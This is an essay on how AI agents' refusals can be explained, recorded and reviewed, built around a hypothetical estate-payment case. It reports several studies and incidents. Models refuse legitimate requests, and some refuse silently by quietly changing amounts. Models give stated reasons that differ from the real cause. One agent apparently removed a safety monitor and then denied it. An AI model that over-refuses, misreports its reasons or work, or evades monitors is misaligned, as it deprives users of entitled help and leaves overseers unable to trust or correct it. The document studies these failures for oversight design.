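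OpenAI gives two reasons for hiding its models' chain of thought: the text may include content that breaks OpenAI's rules, such as a draft answer that the model then rejects, and OpenAI wants to keep the text from competitors. Both are reasons not to show the text to every user, but they are much weaker reasons not to show it to a reviewer who is bound to secrecy, if the text has been stored.

OpenAI has revised the specification several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version changed the refusal style to "safe completion", in which the model offers whatever help it safely can, and OpenAI expected this to make refusals more transparent. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On October 29, 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI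 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

The promise about rules and reasons, one of the commitments OpenAI calls red-line principles, seems to remain in place. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found those principles unchanged. He also welcomes a new section instructing models to make their actions legible and to flag any disagreement with decisions. An agent that followed this section would have to tell the executor that it objected to A's law, rather than quietly prepare equal payments.

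The October version also increases the need for reasons. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. When a model does this, the user has only its explanation to go on.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Nothing built into a language model guarantees that the reason it gives for a refusal is the actual reason it refused. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, by producing a likely continuation of the text so far. Training on people's preferences doesn't solve this, because people can prefer an explanation without knowing whether it is true.

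In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models screen job applications. They changed the applicants' names to signal a different race or sex and kept the qualifications the same. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning showed no sign that race or sex had played a part, so a rejected applicant who read it would have found only remarks about qualifications and experience.

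Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested written reasoning more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so thoroughness is not a good reason for an executor to trust an explanation.

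Another group at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which is how people usually explain addition. A model that has refused an inheritance task may similarly give the reason that people usually give for objecting to such a law, regardless of what led it to refuse.

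Other results are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X was bigger than Y and then whether Y was bigger than X, and measured how often they gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on did it in only 0.04%. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly chosen priorities. The models could describe those priorities fairly accurately, and improved with practice. So explanations can contain real information about causes, and developers can probably train models to give better ones.

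Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, those steps have to reflect much of the real work, whereas on an easy task they may play no part in reaching the answer. Recognising that a law favours sons is easy for a current model, so it could decide to refuse on that ground and write the reasoning afterwards. A refusal that depended on working out each heir's share under two legal systems would be more likely to leave written steps that a reviewer could follow.

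None of these experiments tested moral refusals, and the models in them are now old, but newer models still have the problem. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has found models citing rules that did not seem to exist.

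If the stated reason for a refusal isn't the real one, it can lead people to contest or fix the wrong thing. Suppose the agent cites sex discrimination but actually refused because of the name of country A. A reviewer could replace A with another country that has the same inheritance rule and submit the file again. If the agent then prepares the payments, its stated reason was at best incomplete. The heirs would have wasted their time arguing about equality, and the developer could retrain the model on sex discrimination without fixing the problem.

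A court's decision can be overturned when its stated reasons fail, as the Paris judges' refusal was in the *Le Monde* case. But a model can keep giving new reasons as the executor refutes the old ones. The review scheme therefore has to treat a refusal as wrong once its stated reason fails, unless the developer can show that a different reason caused it.

### How people respond to refusals

People dislike refusals without explanations. In a 2024 study that Li and colleagues cite, Joel Wester and colleagues compared a brief denial with three alternatives, which explained the facts, steered the user towards something else, or expressed an opinion. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked being steered elsewhere.

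In a 2025 study by Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, 480 people rated responses to potentially harmful questions. Giving general information while leaving out actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive made almost no difference to the ratings.

These results support giving reasons, but they measure how people feel about a refusal, not whether they can challenge it. An executor whose agent cheerfully offers to draft a letter about equal shares may be satisfied and never wonder whether the refusal was right. The response that Zheng's participants preferred can also become a silent refusal if the model doesn't mention what it left out. If a developer trained its models only on such ratings, they would probably refuse pleasantly and nobody would contest the refusals.

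A better experiment would give people refusals that contain a known mistake, then count how many notice it and how many find the right place to complain. An operator could run it cheaply with its own customers before launching a review scheme.

### The case against full reasons

Giving full reasons for a refusal can help people with bad intentions, because telling someone which detail triggered it and what would change the answer also tells them what to lie about. OpenAI raises this risk in an example where a user describes himself and asks the model to change his vote. The model should not tailor its arguments to him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

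This is a good argument for keeping some reasons short, as in the pathogen example, but not for leaving out everything. Someone trying to grow a pathogen learns nothing dangerous from being told that the model refused and where to complain, and a reviewer can see the full reasons in private. In ordinary cases, the agent can ask for evidence that is harder to fake than a claim. An executor can easily type that the heirs have agreed, but forging a court ruling is harder, and the operator can check the case number.

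OpenAI also tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That rule is compatible with a statement of reasons as long as the conditions concern the estate rather than the executor's motives, which the executor should not have to defend to software.

Another worry is that giving more reasons for refusals could easily lead models to moralise more. Li and colleagues found that models often tell users that their request is wrong. They did so in about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude. Some expressions of concern also implied an accusation, as when a model answered a violent request by recommending a mental health professional.

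An agent can name a value without judging the user. If it writes "A's law gives the son twice a daughter's share," the executor knows what the objection is. "I cannot take part in discrimination" is less specific about the case and implies that the executor wants to discriminate, although the executor did not write A's law and may dislike it. Courteous wording matters less. Over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 included an apology. By early 2026 the share had fallen to between 0% and 4%, and appellants have lost nothing as a result.

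Invented explanations are a harder problem. A refusal without a reason is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone, while a plausible false reason can cost the heirs a lawyer's fee. One remedy is to separate what the system's logs record, such as whether a filter intervened, from the value and the trigger, which the statement can present as the model's own account. Another is to make that account testable by including what would change the answer. Both remedies assume that someone will eventually test the account. If nobody will, an operator should give only the source of the refusal and the address for appeals, since a detailed explanation would suggest unwarranted certainty.

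### Two statements for the estate

A poor statement to the executor might read:

> I'm not able to help with these payments, as they would support gender discrimination, which goes against my guidelines. I'd be happy to help you plan a fairer distribution instead!

This refusal gives a reason, so it would count among the better ones in many surveys. But it mixes the model's moral view with its developer's rules, mentions no figures and gives no address. The offer at the end is the worst part, because an executor who accepts it may divide the estate equally without any legal basis.

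A good statement takes more space:

> The agent has finished the inventory and the letters to the bank, but it has not prepared the three payments, and no money has moved. The AI model declined to prepare them. The system log shows no block by a safety filter and no instruction from the software company against payments, and the agent has found no court order or statute that forbids them. The model's explanation is that sons and daughters should inherit equally. The developer's published rules support human rights in general but do not mention inheritance. Under A's law the son would receive 450,000 euros and each daughter 225,000, because of their sex. Equal shares would be 300,000 euros each. The agent has not determined whether courts in B would apply A's law. This refusal does not change what anyone is entitled to, so it is not a reason to divide the estate differently. The agent will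 prepare the payments if you upload a court ruling that A's law governs the shares, or an agreement on the shares signed by all three heirs. You, the son or either daughter can ask for a review within 30 days by writing to the address below. You can also prepare the payments without the agent, but it is best to get legal advice first.

The second paragraph is based mostly on the log, so it should be right even if the model's account of its motives is wrong. The third is the most likely to be wrong, and its wording makes clear whose explanation it is. The promise about a court ruling lets the executor catch a false explanation without technical knowledge, because if the agent still refuses after the ruling arrives, the refusal had another cause.

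The full seven-paragraph statement makes sense where a refusal affects someone's money or legal position. A sentence or two is enough for most other refusals, such as a chatbot declining to write a joke. In the inheritance case, the software should also send the statement to the son and the daughters. Otherwise they can use their right to a review only if the executor tells them about the refusal.

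## Keeping a record that a reviewer can use

A refusal record is the stored data from which a reviewer can reconstruct a refusal. Suppose the son complains, three months after the agent declined to prepare the payments, that it should have applied A's law. If nobody stored the request and whatever shaped the answer, the reviewer has only the statement of reasons, which the model partly wrote.

### What to store

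| Item | In the estate | What a reviewer can decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| The request and its context | The executor's instruction, earlier messages and the documents the agent read | Whether the agent understood the task |
| The operator's instructions | The software company's hidden text | Whether the operator had switched off payments |
| Model and filter versions, with settings | The exact version and the level of randomness | Whether a later test runs the same system |
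| Filter scores | 0.2, where the filter blocks at 0.8 | Whether a filter caused the refusal |
| Tools used | The agent searched a legal database and never opened the bank connection | Whether the agent lacked access or never tried |
| Law and jurisdiction assumed | A's inheritance statute, with its date, and the courts of B | Whether the agent had the right law in mind |
| Written reasoning, where available | The model's notes before it answered | Whether anything in them contradicts the stated reason |
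| The reason given | The statement sent to the executor and the heirs | What the heirs were able to contest |
| What happened next | The executor tried again twice, then paid equal shares by hand | Who lost money, and how urgent a remedy is |

The record has to include the information the agent had about the person asking. Lawfare's workshop proceedings raise the possibility that an agent learns to refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman. A reviewer can't check for this without that information.

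The law the agent assumed is probably the item most often missing from the record, because an agent can object to a statute without saying which version it means. The operator can require the agent to record the country, the statute and its date before it answers. If country A had equalised its inheritance shares last year, the agent would have objected to a rule that no longer exists, and the reviewer could settle the complaint without deciding the moral question.

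No single party holds all nine items. The software company has its own instructions and the tool log, the developer has any hidden reasoning, and only the executor knows what happened to the estate. The software company therefore needs a contract that requires the developer to hand over its part of the record when someone complains.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is discussing two draft formats for such records. *Verifiable ACRs* (IETF, 2026), on "agent conversation records", covers messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events, so it could hold most of the items in the table. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a much less detailed record. The system logs that a request has arrived before any safety check, then logs exactly one outcome, either a refusal, a generated answer or an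 error. The model's identity and the reason for refusing are optional, and the system must not store the request itself. An auditor could use this record to confirm that the system logged a refusal and when, but, as Kamimura acknowledges, not that the refusal was correct.

### How it differs from a court file

A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a request and later accept an identical one. A court file documents a single decision, and when the Cour de cassation reviewed the Paris judgment against *Le Monde*'s creditors, it did not have to ask whether the same judges would have ruled differently on another day.

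Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model responds differently to the same request. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful requests to each of four small models 20 times, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Another model labeled the answers as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times.

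Setting the temperature to zero should remove randomness, but 5% to 12% of requests still got mixed labels. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling. So even a complete record does not guarantee that a reviewer can reproduce the original answer.

The models were least consistent where the boundaries of harm were unclear. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agree. By that measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A dispute over a foreign inheritance law is probably closer to the copyright requests. But all four models were much smaller than those behind today's leading agents, and all the prompts were harmful, so a reviewer should measure the agent in question instead of relying on these percentages.

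Rerunning a refused request requires the model that refused it, and developers withdraw old versions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force since June 2026, already lists three versions of Claude Fable. If a review is slow, the model may no longer be available to anyone outside the developer. An operator that uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can keep a copy. Other operators should rerun the request as soon as a complaint arrives and store the answers.

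### Replaying the inheritance request

Suppose the model is still available. The reviewer restores the request, the documents, the operator's instructions and the settings, and runs the task 20 times in a copy of the system that cannot move money. The agent refuses in 12 runs and prepares the payments as requested in the other 8.

The observed refusal rate is 12/20, or 60%. Because 20 runs is a small sample, the reviewer also needs a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. The Wilson interval, which Larsen also uses, is a standard way to calculate one. Here p is the observed rate (0.6), n is the number of runs (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

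- Centre: (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.696 / 1.192 = 0.584
- Half-width: z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.235 / 1.192 = 0.197

The interval is about 39% to 78%, so the reviewer can't be sure that the agent refuses more often than not. About 90 runs would narrow the range to 10 percentage points on either side, and about 370 runs would narrow it to 5.

Even so, the reviewer has learned that the agent has no settled answer. If the true refusal rate is 60%, two executors with identical estates would get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An executor who tried three more times after a refusal would have a 78% chance of getting the payments (1 − 0.6³), so the refusal does little to protect the daughters from a persistent executor. Similarly, Larsen found that among requests that a model had fully answered at least once in 20 runs, the median expected number of tries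 to get an answer was two.

The reviewer learns much less from the replay about whether the agent was right. The 12 refusals were wrong if courts in B would apply A's rule, and the 8 sets of payments were wrong if they would reject it. Unless the law leaves both answers open, the agent made at least 8 mistakes, but the reviewer needs a legal judgment to know which ones they were. An agent that refused all 20 times would be far more consistent but could still be wrong every time.

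The rate can still help the reviewer decide what to do next. If the agent almost never refuses on replay, the original refusal was probably a fluke, and running the task again may solve the executor's problem. If it almost always refuses, the objection is built into the model or its instructions, and the complaint should go to whoever controls them. At 60%, a person should make the decision, because another run could easily go either way.

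A person should also read the 20 answers. Larsen used two models as judges, and they agreed on 89% of the answers that both had labelled. One model gave different labels to identical texts. The person reading needs a third category for runs in which the agent prepares payments but changes the amounts.

### Finding refusals that leave no marker

If an agent quietly prepares three payments of 300,000 euros, the log shows that it completed its task. Kamimura's format would record a generated answer, like any other success. To catch a silent refusal, the operator has to compare what the executor asked for with what the agent produced.

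This is easy for payments. Ordinary software can work out the shares from the executor's instruction and hold back any payment that doesn't match them. It would hold back the son's payment of 300,000 euros because the instruction implied 450,000.

Letters and legal summaries are harder to check. The operator can require the agent to list each part of the task as done, changed or left out, and store the list with the result. An agent that hides a refusal may also fill in the list wrongly, but a reviewer can find a false entry by comparing the list with the text, which is much easier than noticing that a paragraph is missing.

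A second model could compare every request with its answer, but false alarms would overwhelm the operator. Suppose 10 in 10,000 tasks contain a silent refusal, and the checking model catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary tasks. With about 500 false alarms, fewer than 2 in 100 flags would be real. The operator can reduce the load by checking only tasks that affect someone's money or legal position. People should also read a random sample of the tasks that the checker passed, to estimate how many silent refusals it misses.

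### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It doesn't expressly require any log to include refusals or the reasons for them.

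These duties bind providers, who put a system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally. Providers must build in the logging, keep the logs for at least six months, as datenschutz notizen explains, and give the authorities access. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. In the inheritance case, the software company would be the provider and a law firm acting as executor would be a deployer. A relative acting as executor would be neither, because the duties do not cover private use.

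None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them less than a week beforehand, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, essential services and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices.

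The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) also exempts systems that are already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches its estate software in November 2027 and doesn't change its design significantly could therefore avoid the logging duty for years, even if the software counted as high-risk.

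The executor's agent probably would not count as high-risk, because an executor is not a judge. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats a tool that helps a judge apply the law to the facts as high-risk, but not a chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and documents. If the heirs' dispute reached a court in B and the judge used AI to draft the ruling, the Act would require logs from the judge's software but not from the agent that started the dispute.

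### What developers say they keep

Developers store conversations mainly to detect misuse. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, the interface through which operators use its models. These logs may include requests, answers and classifier outputs. Eligible API customers can have zero data retention instead. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep requests or answers after processing them under this arrangement.

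Anthropic has restricted zero retention for its strongest models and now stores their inputs and outputs for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It exempts some organisations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives separate periods for consumers, which Anthropic also applies to business customers' flagged chats and feedback.

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
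| Logs of high-risk systems under the AI Act, once the duty applies | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI API logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not kept after processing |
| Anthropic's strongest models, for organisations that previously had zero retention | 30 days |
| Chats that a consumer deletes from Anthropic's apps | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Chats that Anthropic's systems flag as violations | Up to 2 years |
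| Safety scores for those flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Data attached to feedback sent to Anthropic | 5 years |

The AI Act's six months is a minimum, whereas most of the developers' retention periods are maximums. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for years, but a request to pay out an estate is unlikely to be flagged as a violation, so the longer period probably won't cover it. Even if a chat is flagged, the company may eventually have its score but not its text. An executor using a consumer app can probably best preserve the evidence by clicking the thumbs-down button under the refusal, since Anthropic keeps the data associated with such feedback for five years.

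Keeping a record for 30 days is too short for an appeal. The statement to the heirs gave them 30 days to ask for a review, so the developer could delete its copy on the day the son's complaint arrives. The operator should keep its own copy for longer, and everyone who holds a copy should stop its deletion once a complaint arrives.

### Privacy and access

A full record of the estate contains names, family relationships, bank details and perhaps a quarrel over the will. The son and the daughters never chose to use the agent, and the longer the operator keeps their data, the more people may see it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits how long companies may store such data. White & Case noted in summer 2026 that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation, so operators cannot count on looser rules.

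Deleting records soon after a refusal reduces what can leak, but it favours whoever hears of the refusal first. For example, an executor knows at once, while a daughter living abroad may learn of it only when the estate's accounts arrive months later, by which time the record may be gone.

If an operator stored the full record only after an appeal, it would lose the records of silent refusals and wrongful compliance that nobody noticed. As a partial solution, the executor could keep the request while the operator keeps only its hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing a single character changes the code, so a reviewer can check that the executor's copy is genuine. The executor never sees the operator's instructions or the filter scores, so can't supply those. Kamimura also warns that someone can guess a request and check whether its hash matches. If the estate software writes its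 requests from a template, a relative who knows the names and amounts might well succeed.

Another option is to keep every conversation but restrict who can read it. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains from its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. An appeal scheme could copy this arrangement and add an outside reviewer, because otherwise the company whose model refused would control the evidence. Anthropic also lets eligible organisations manage their own encryption keys, but an operator with the keys could be just as reluctant to open an embarrassing record.

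The reviewer should see the whole record, and the heirs should see the parts they need to argue their case. The son, for example, needs the request, the law assumed and the reason given, but not his sisters' bank details. If the reviewer relies on a confidential instruction from the operator, the heirs should at least learn its substance. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. An equality body in B could use this power if the system were high-risk, but the daughters could not.

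A further IETF draft points out that operators can change the logs they control. Sealing a record doesn't prevent this. In the tamper-evident log Kamimura proposes, the AI system signs each entry and registers it with an outside service, which returns a receipt. An auditor can then detect later changes and see when a logged request has no recorded outcome.

But an auditor cannot detect a request that the system never logged. If someone removes a request together with its outcome, the totals still match, and the auditor can find the gap only by checking the outside service's own list. That list doesn't help if the service colludes with the company. Kamimura knows of no outside organisation that has implemented the format, and no court, regulator or auditor has yet accepted a package of these records as evidence.

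For refusals that affect someone's money or legal position, the operator should probably keep the full record under seal for at least six months, register its hash with an outside service on the first day, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone affected complains. It should do the same for a random sample of completed tasks, so that records of silent refusals aren't deleted along with those of routine work. Lower-stakes refusals don't justify storing anyone's conversation for that long.

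## Choosing the standard a reviewer applies

A reviewer can learn from a full record what the agent did, but not whether it was right to refuse. A court takes its standard from its forum, so a judge in B applies B's basic principles, and B's higher courts can correct the judge. A language model serves executors all over the world and has no forum from which to take a standard.

### The missing forum

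The executor and the bank account may be in B, the family in A, the servers in Ireland and the developer in California. Kolt and colleagues list all these kinds of places, and those where other affected people live, as possible sources of the law an AI system should follow. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. Some of these parties have an obvious interest in the answer. A developer might pick its home law for every customer, and an executor who favours the son could pick A's.

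Finding the right rule for a given forum seems easier than choosing the forum. In the tests that *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports, GPT followed the choice-of-law rules in every instance, whatever the forum, but it still needed to be given a forum. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds that an AI system must distinguish between which court can hear a case and whose law governs it. An agent that confuses the two might apply B's inheritance law merely because B's courts can hear the dispute, or ignore B's principles because A's law governs the shares.

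A sensible solution is for the reviewer to use the same forum as the court that would hear the dispute if the heirs sued, which here is B's. That court can overrule the executor, the software company and the reviewer anyway. This works less well if courts in several countries could hear the case, or if the task would never reach a court. The operator should therefore include a rule for choosing the forum in its terms before any dispute arises, so that nobody can choose a forum to get the result they want.

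### The law of a chosen country

O'Keefe and colleagues make the best-developed argument for using law as the standard. They start by noting that a few companies choose the values of their models, and that these companies' staff are not representative of the models' users. The law of a republic is imperfect too, but they argue that no other single source of values is as legitimate. In the United States, for example, a new law has to pass two chambers with different electorates, and independent courts can strike it down if it violates basic rights.

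They also argue that legal arguments are easier to assess than moral ones, and they rely on law's settled ways of resolving disputes. If two reviewers disagree about whether B tolerates a double share for sons, they can read B's constitution and case law, and an heir can ask a judge.

A reviewer who applies B's law has to predict what B's courts would do. American federal courts do the same when they apply a state's law and the state's own courts have not settled the point. They make an "*Erie* guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that only some reasons may count in such a guess. A federal judge may not base it on the fact that the judge with the deciding vote is easy to bribe, for instance. Similarly, a reviewer may not count the sisters' inability to afford a lawyer as a reason to think the son would win.

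Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that laws can lag behind society, reflect the biases of dominant groups and conflict with the laws of other countries. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may also get around its purpose. One that follows the spirit of the law has to work out that purpose, which requires the value judgments that the law was supposed to replace.

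The public policy exception seems to confirm this last point. No statute lists every foreign rule that B finds intolerable, so the reviewer has to judge how badly the double share offends B's principles. But this judgment is much easier to check than a personal conviction, because it is about B's values and the reviewer can cite B's constitution and rulings as evidence.

A harder problem is that the chosen law may itself be unjust. If the heirs' dispute belonged in A's courts, they would be unlikely to reject A's own statute as contrary to A's public policy. Strict compliance also carries risks. Lawfare's workshop proceedings warn that automatic compliance could lead to some rules being enforced more aggressively than legislators ever intended. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes be able to act in ways that may be unlawful, and they do not want law to be its only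 constraint.

### International human rights law

Human rights law largely avoids the problem of the missing forum, because it claims to apply everywhere. Kolt and colleagues mention it as a possible standard for AI systems, including where a country's law violates human rights. It is therefore most useful where the chosen country's law fails. If a government orders the persecution of a minority, for example, a reviewer who applies only that government's law has no basis for upholding an AI's refusal to help.

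The daughters also have considerable legal support. Nearly every state has ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, which requires them to change or abolish discriminatory laws. However, several states with inheritance laws like A's ratified it with reservations for Islamic law. The convention also binds states, and it doesn't govern how a private executor divides an estate when a national statute has already set the shares.

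The main objection is that human rights are broad and someone has to weigh them against each other. The son can invoke his right to property, and the family can invoke its freedom of religion. Human rights courts weigh such claims slowly and case by case, and often leave states some room to differ. A reviewer who treated every unequal rule as a violation would be much stricter than national courts, which sometimes enforce a foreign judgment despite an infringement of the European Convention on Human Rights.

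According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's original constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the revised version does not.

### The developer's behaviour specification

Of the four standards, only the specification was written for the model in question. OpenAI argues that a public specification lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended, and that specific rules make answers to similar requests more consistent. A company can also train and test its models against its specification. OpenAI publishes test scenarios meant to cover as many of its specification's statements as possible. If a reviewer finds that the specification required the model to prepare lawful paperwork, the developer can hardly call the standard unfair.

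But the developer is also a party to the dispute. If its own rules are the only standard, it can lose an appeal only when the model disobeyed them, however bad the rules are. A developer that told its models to refuse all work involving religious inheritance law would win every case like the son's. Kolt and colleagues criticise the documents that set out such rules for lacking public input and for explaining broad principles such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short examples.

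OpenAI's specification doesn't mention inheritance, so a reviewer would have to decide how it applies. OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to interpret it. If OpenAI alone makes those rulings, the heirs have no independent interpretation to rely on. A reviewer can reasonably give weight to an interpretation OpenAI published before the dispute, but much less to one it produces in its own defence.

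### The model's own moral judgment

Moral judgment covers situations that neither a legislature nor a developer foresaw when writing the rules. It is also needed because some rules are monstrous. An agent that can recognise an order to assist in genocide as monstrous, without looking it up, is safer than one that cannot.

OpenAI nevertheless rejects this as a general basis for deciding which instructions to obey. It says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow the chain of command even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI does not want to rule on moral questions for everyone who uses its models. It also argues that greater intelligence would not settle those questions, because many have no answer that everyone accepts and intelligence does not tell a model which value to sacrifice.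 If models had only a vague instruction to be helpful and safe, people would also have no text to argue about.

OpenAI is defending its own document, but its argument is persuasive for contested laws. It would be unwise for a single model to overrule, in every country at once, an inheritance rule that many millions of people live under. The argument is less persuasive for genocide, where the disagreement that worries OpenAI hardly exists.

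Another problem with using the model's own judgment as the standard of review is that almost every sincere refusal would pass, since the reviewer would be asking only whether the model did what it judged to be right. At most, the reviewer could check whether the model judges similar cases alike.

### How models treat rules that deserve no obedience

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models consider the quality of a rule before they refuse to help someone break it. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules came from a body with no right to make them, such as a military junta. Some were unjust or absurd, and some were sound but unfairly applied, for instance retroactively. Others were sound, but the user had a compelling reason to break them. In the control group, the rules were sound and the user had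 no good reason to break them. The rules came from 19 types of rule-maker, ranging from national governments to landlords and families.

Automated checks removed cases that gave a model a separate reason to refuse, such as a request to forge a document. Of the rest, they kept only those where a politically moderate person would immediately see that the rule was unjust, misapplied or illegitimate, or that the exception was warranted. In one remaining case, a volunteer who leaves water in the desert for refugees asks how to disconnect a truck's GPS transponder, because a new law treats leaving the water as aiding illegal entry. GPT-5.4 Mini declined and offered to draft a message to civil liberties groups.

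The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Nemotron. GPT-5.4 then scored each answer without being told which model wrote it. It counted an answer as help only if the user could act on it, so answers that offered only sympathy, general information or a referral to a lawyer counted as refusals. It also recorded whether the model had examined reasons the rule might not deserve obedience, and whether it had cited a harm unrelated to the rule, such as physical danger. Two people checked 200 of the scores. They agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether the model had helped, but found that it too often credited models with examining the rule.

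Excluding the control group, the models refused 75.4% of 19,430 requests. In 43.5% of those refusals, or about a third of all answers (0.754 × 0.435 = 0.328), the response did not address whether the rule deserved to be followed. The true share is probably higher because the scoring was generous. Many requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in other situations, such as how to defeat an alarm, but the models also refused 59.6% of the requests that did not.

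| Model | Helped when the user had good grounds to break the rule | Helped in the control group | Refused despite good grounds, without examining the rule or citing a separate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 58.0% | 33.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 3.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 9.7% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Grok-4 helped most often, but it also helped a third of the people who had no good reason to break a sound rule. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped about equally often, but Claude was much less likely to refuse without considering either the rule or other harms. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering barely changed how often it helped.

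Not all of these refusals were mistakes. A model cannot check the volunteer's story, and instructions for disabling a tracker work just as well for a smuggler. Pattison and colleagues made sure each story contained enough facts to judge the rule, but a real user can invent facts. The researchers also tested only obvious cases. A's inheritance law would probably have failed their check, since its defenders can point out that sons in such systems often have to support their relatives.

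The executor's situation also differs from the one the study tested, because the executor wants to follow a rule over the agent's objection, while the volunteer wants to break one. Models that side with rules this often might well prepare the unequal payments without comment. Wrongful compliance could therefore be more common than wrongful refusal in estates like this one, though the study did not measure that.

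It does show a problem with using the model's moral judgment as the standard. In more than half of the refusals, the model had considered whether the rule deserved obedience and refused anyway. If a model explains why a rule is unjust but declines to help anyone avoid it, the reviewer first has to decide whether the explanation or the refusal counts as the model's judgment.

### How much weight the first decision gets

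The reviewer also has to decide how much to trust the agent's decision. At one end of the scale, the reviewer decides afresh, as if the agent had never answered. In the middle, the reviewer corrects only clear errors. Under a test the US Supreme Court set out in 1948, an appeal court can overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge was mistaken. At the other end, the reviewer asks only whether a reasonable decision-maker could have refused, so a refusal can stand even if the reviewer is convinced it was a mistake.

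Appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses, and they defer to officials partly because a legislature gave those officials the power to decide. Neither reason applies to an AI agent, because the reviewer can read the same documents and no legislature authorised the agent to decide who inherits. An agent that refuses in 12 of 20 replays also has no consistent answer to defer to, since its original answer was partly due to chance.

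Cost is a better argument for deference, since an operator with thousands of appeals cannot investigate each one from scratch. The other good argument is that some mistakes are harder to undo than others. Suppose a reviewer has 100 appeals and can estimate how likely each refusal is to be wrong:

| Appeals | Chance that the refusal was wrong | Decides afresh | Corrects clear errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
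| 30 | 95% | Overturns | Overturns |
| 40 | 70% | Overturns | Leaves in place |
| 30 | 20% | Leaves in place | Leaves in place |

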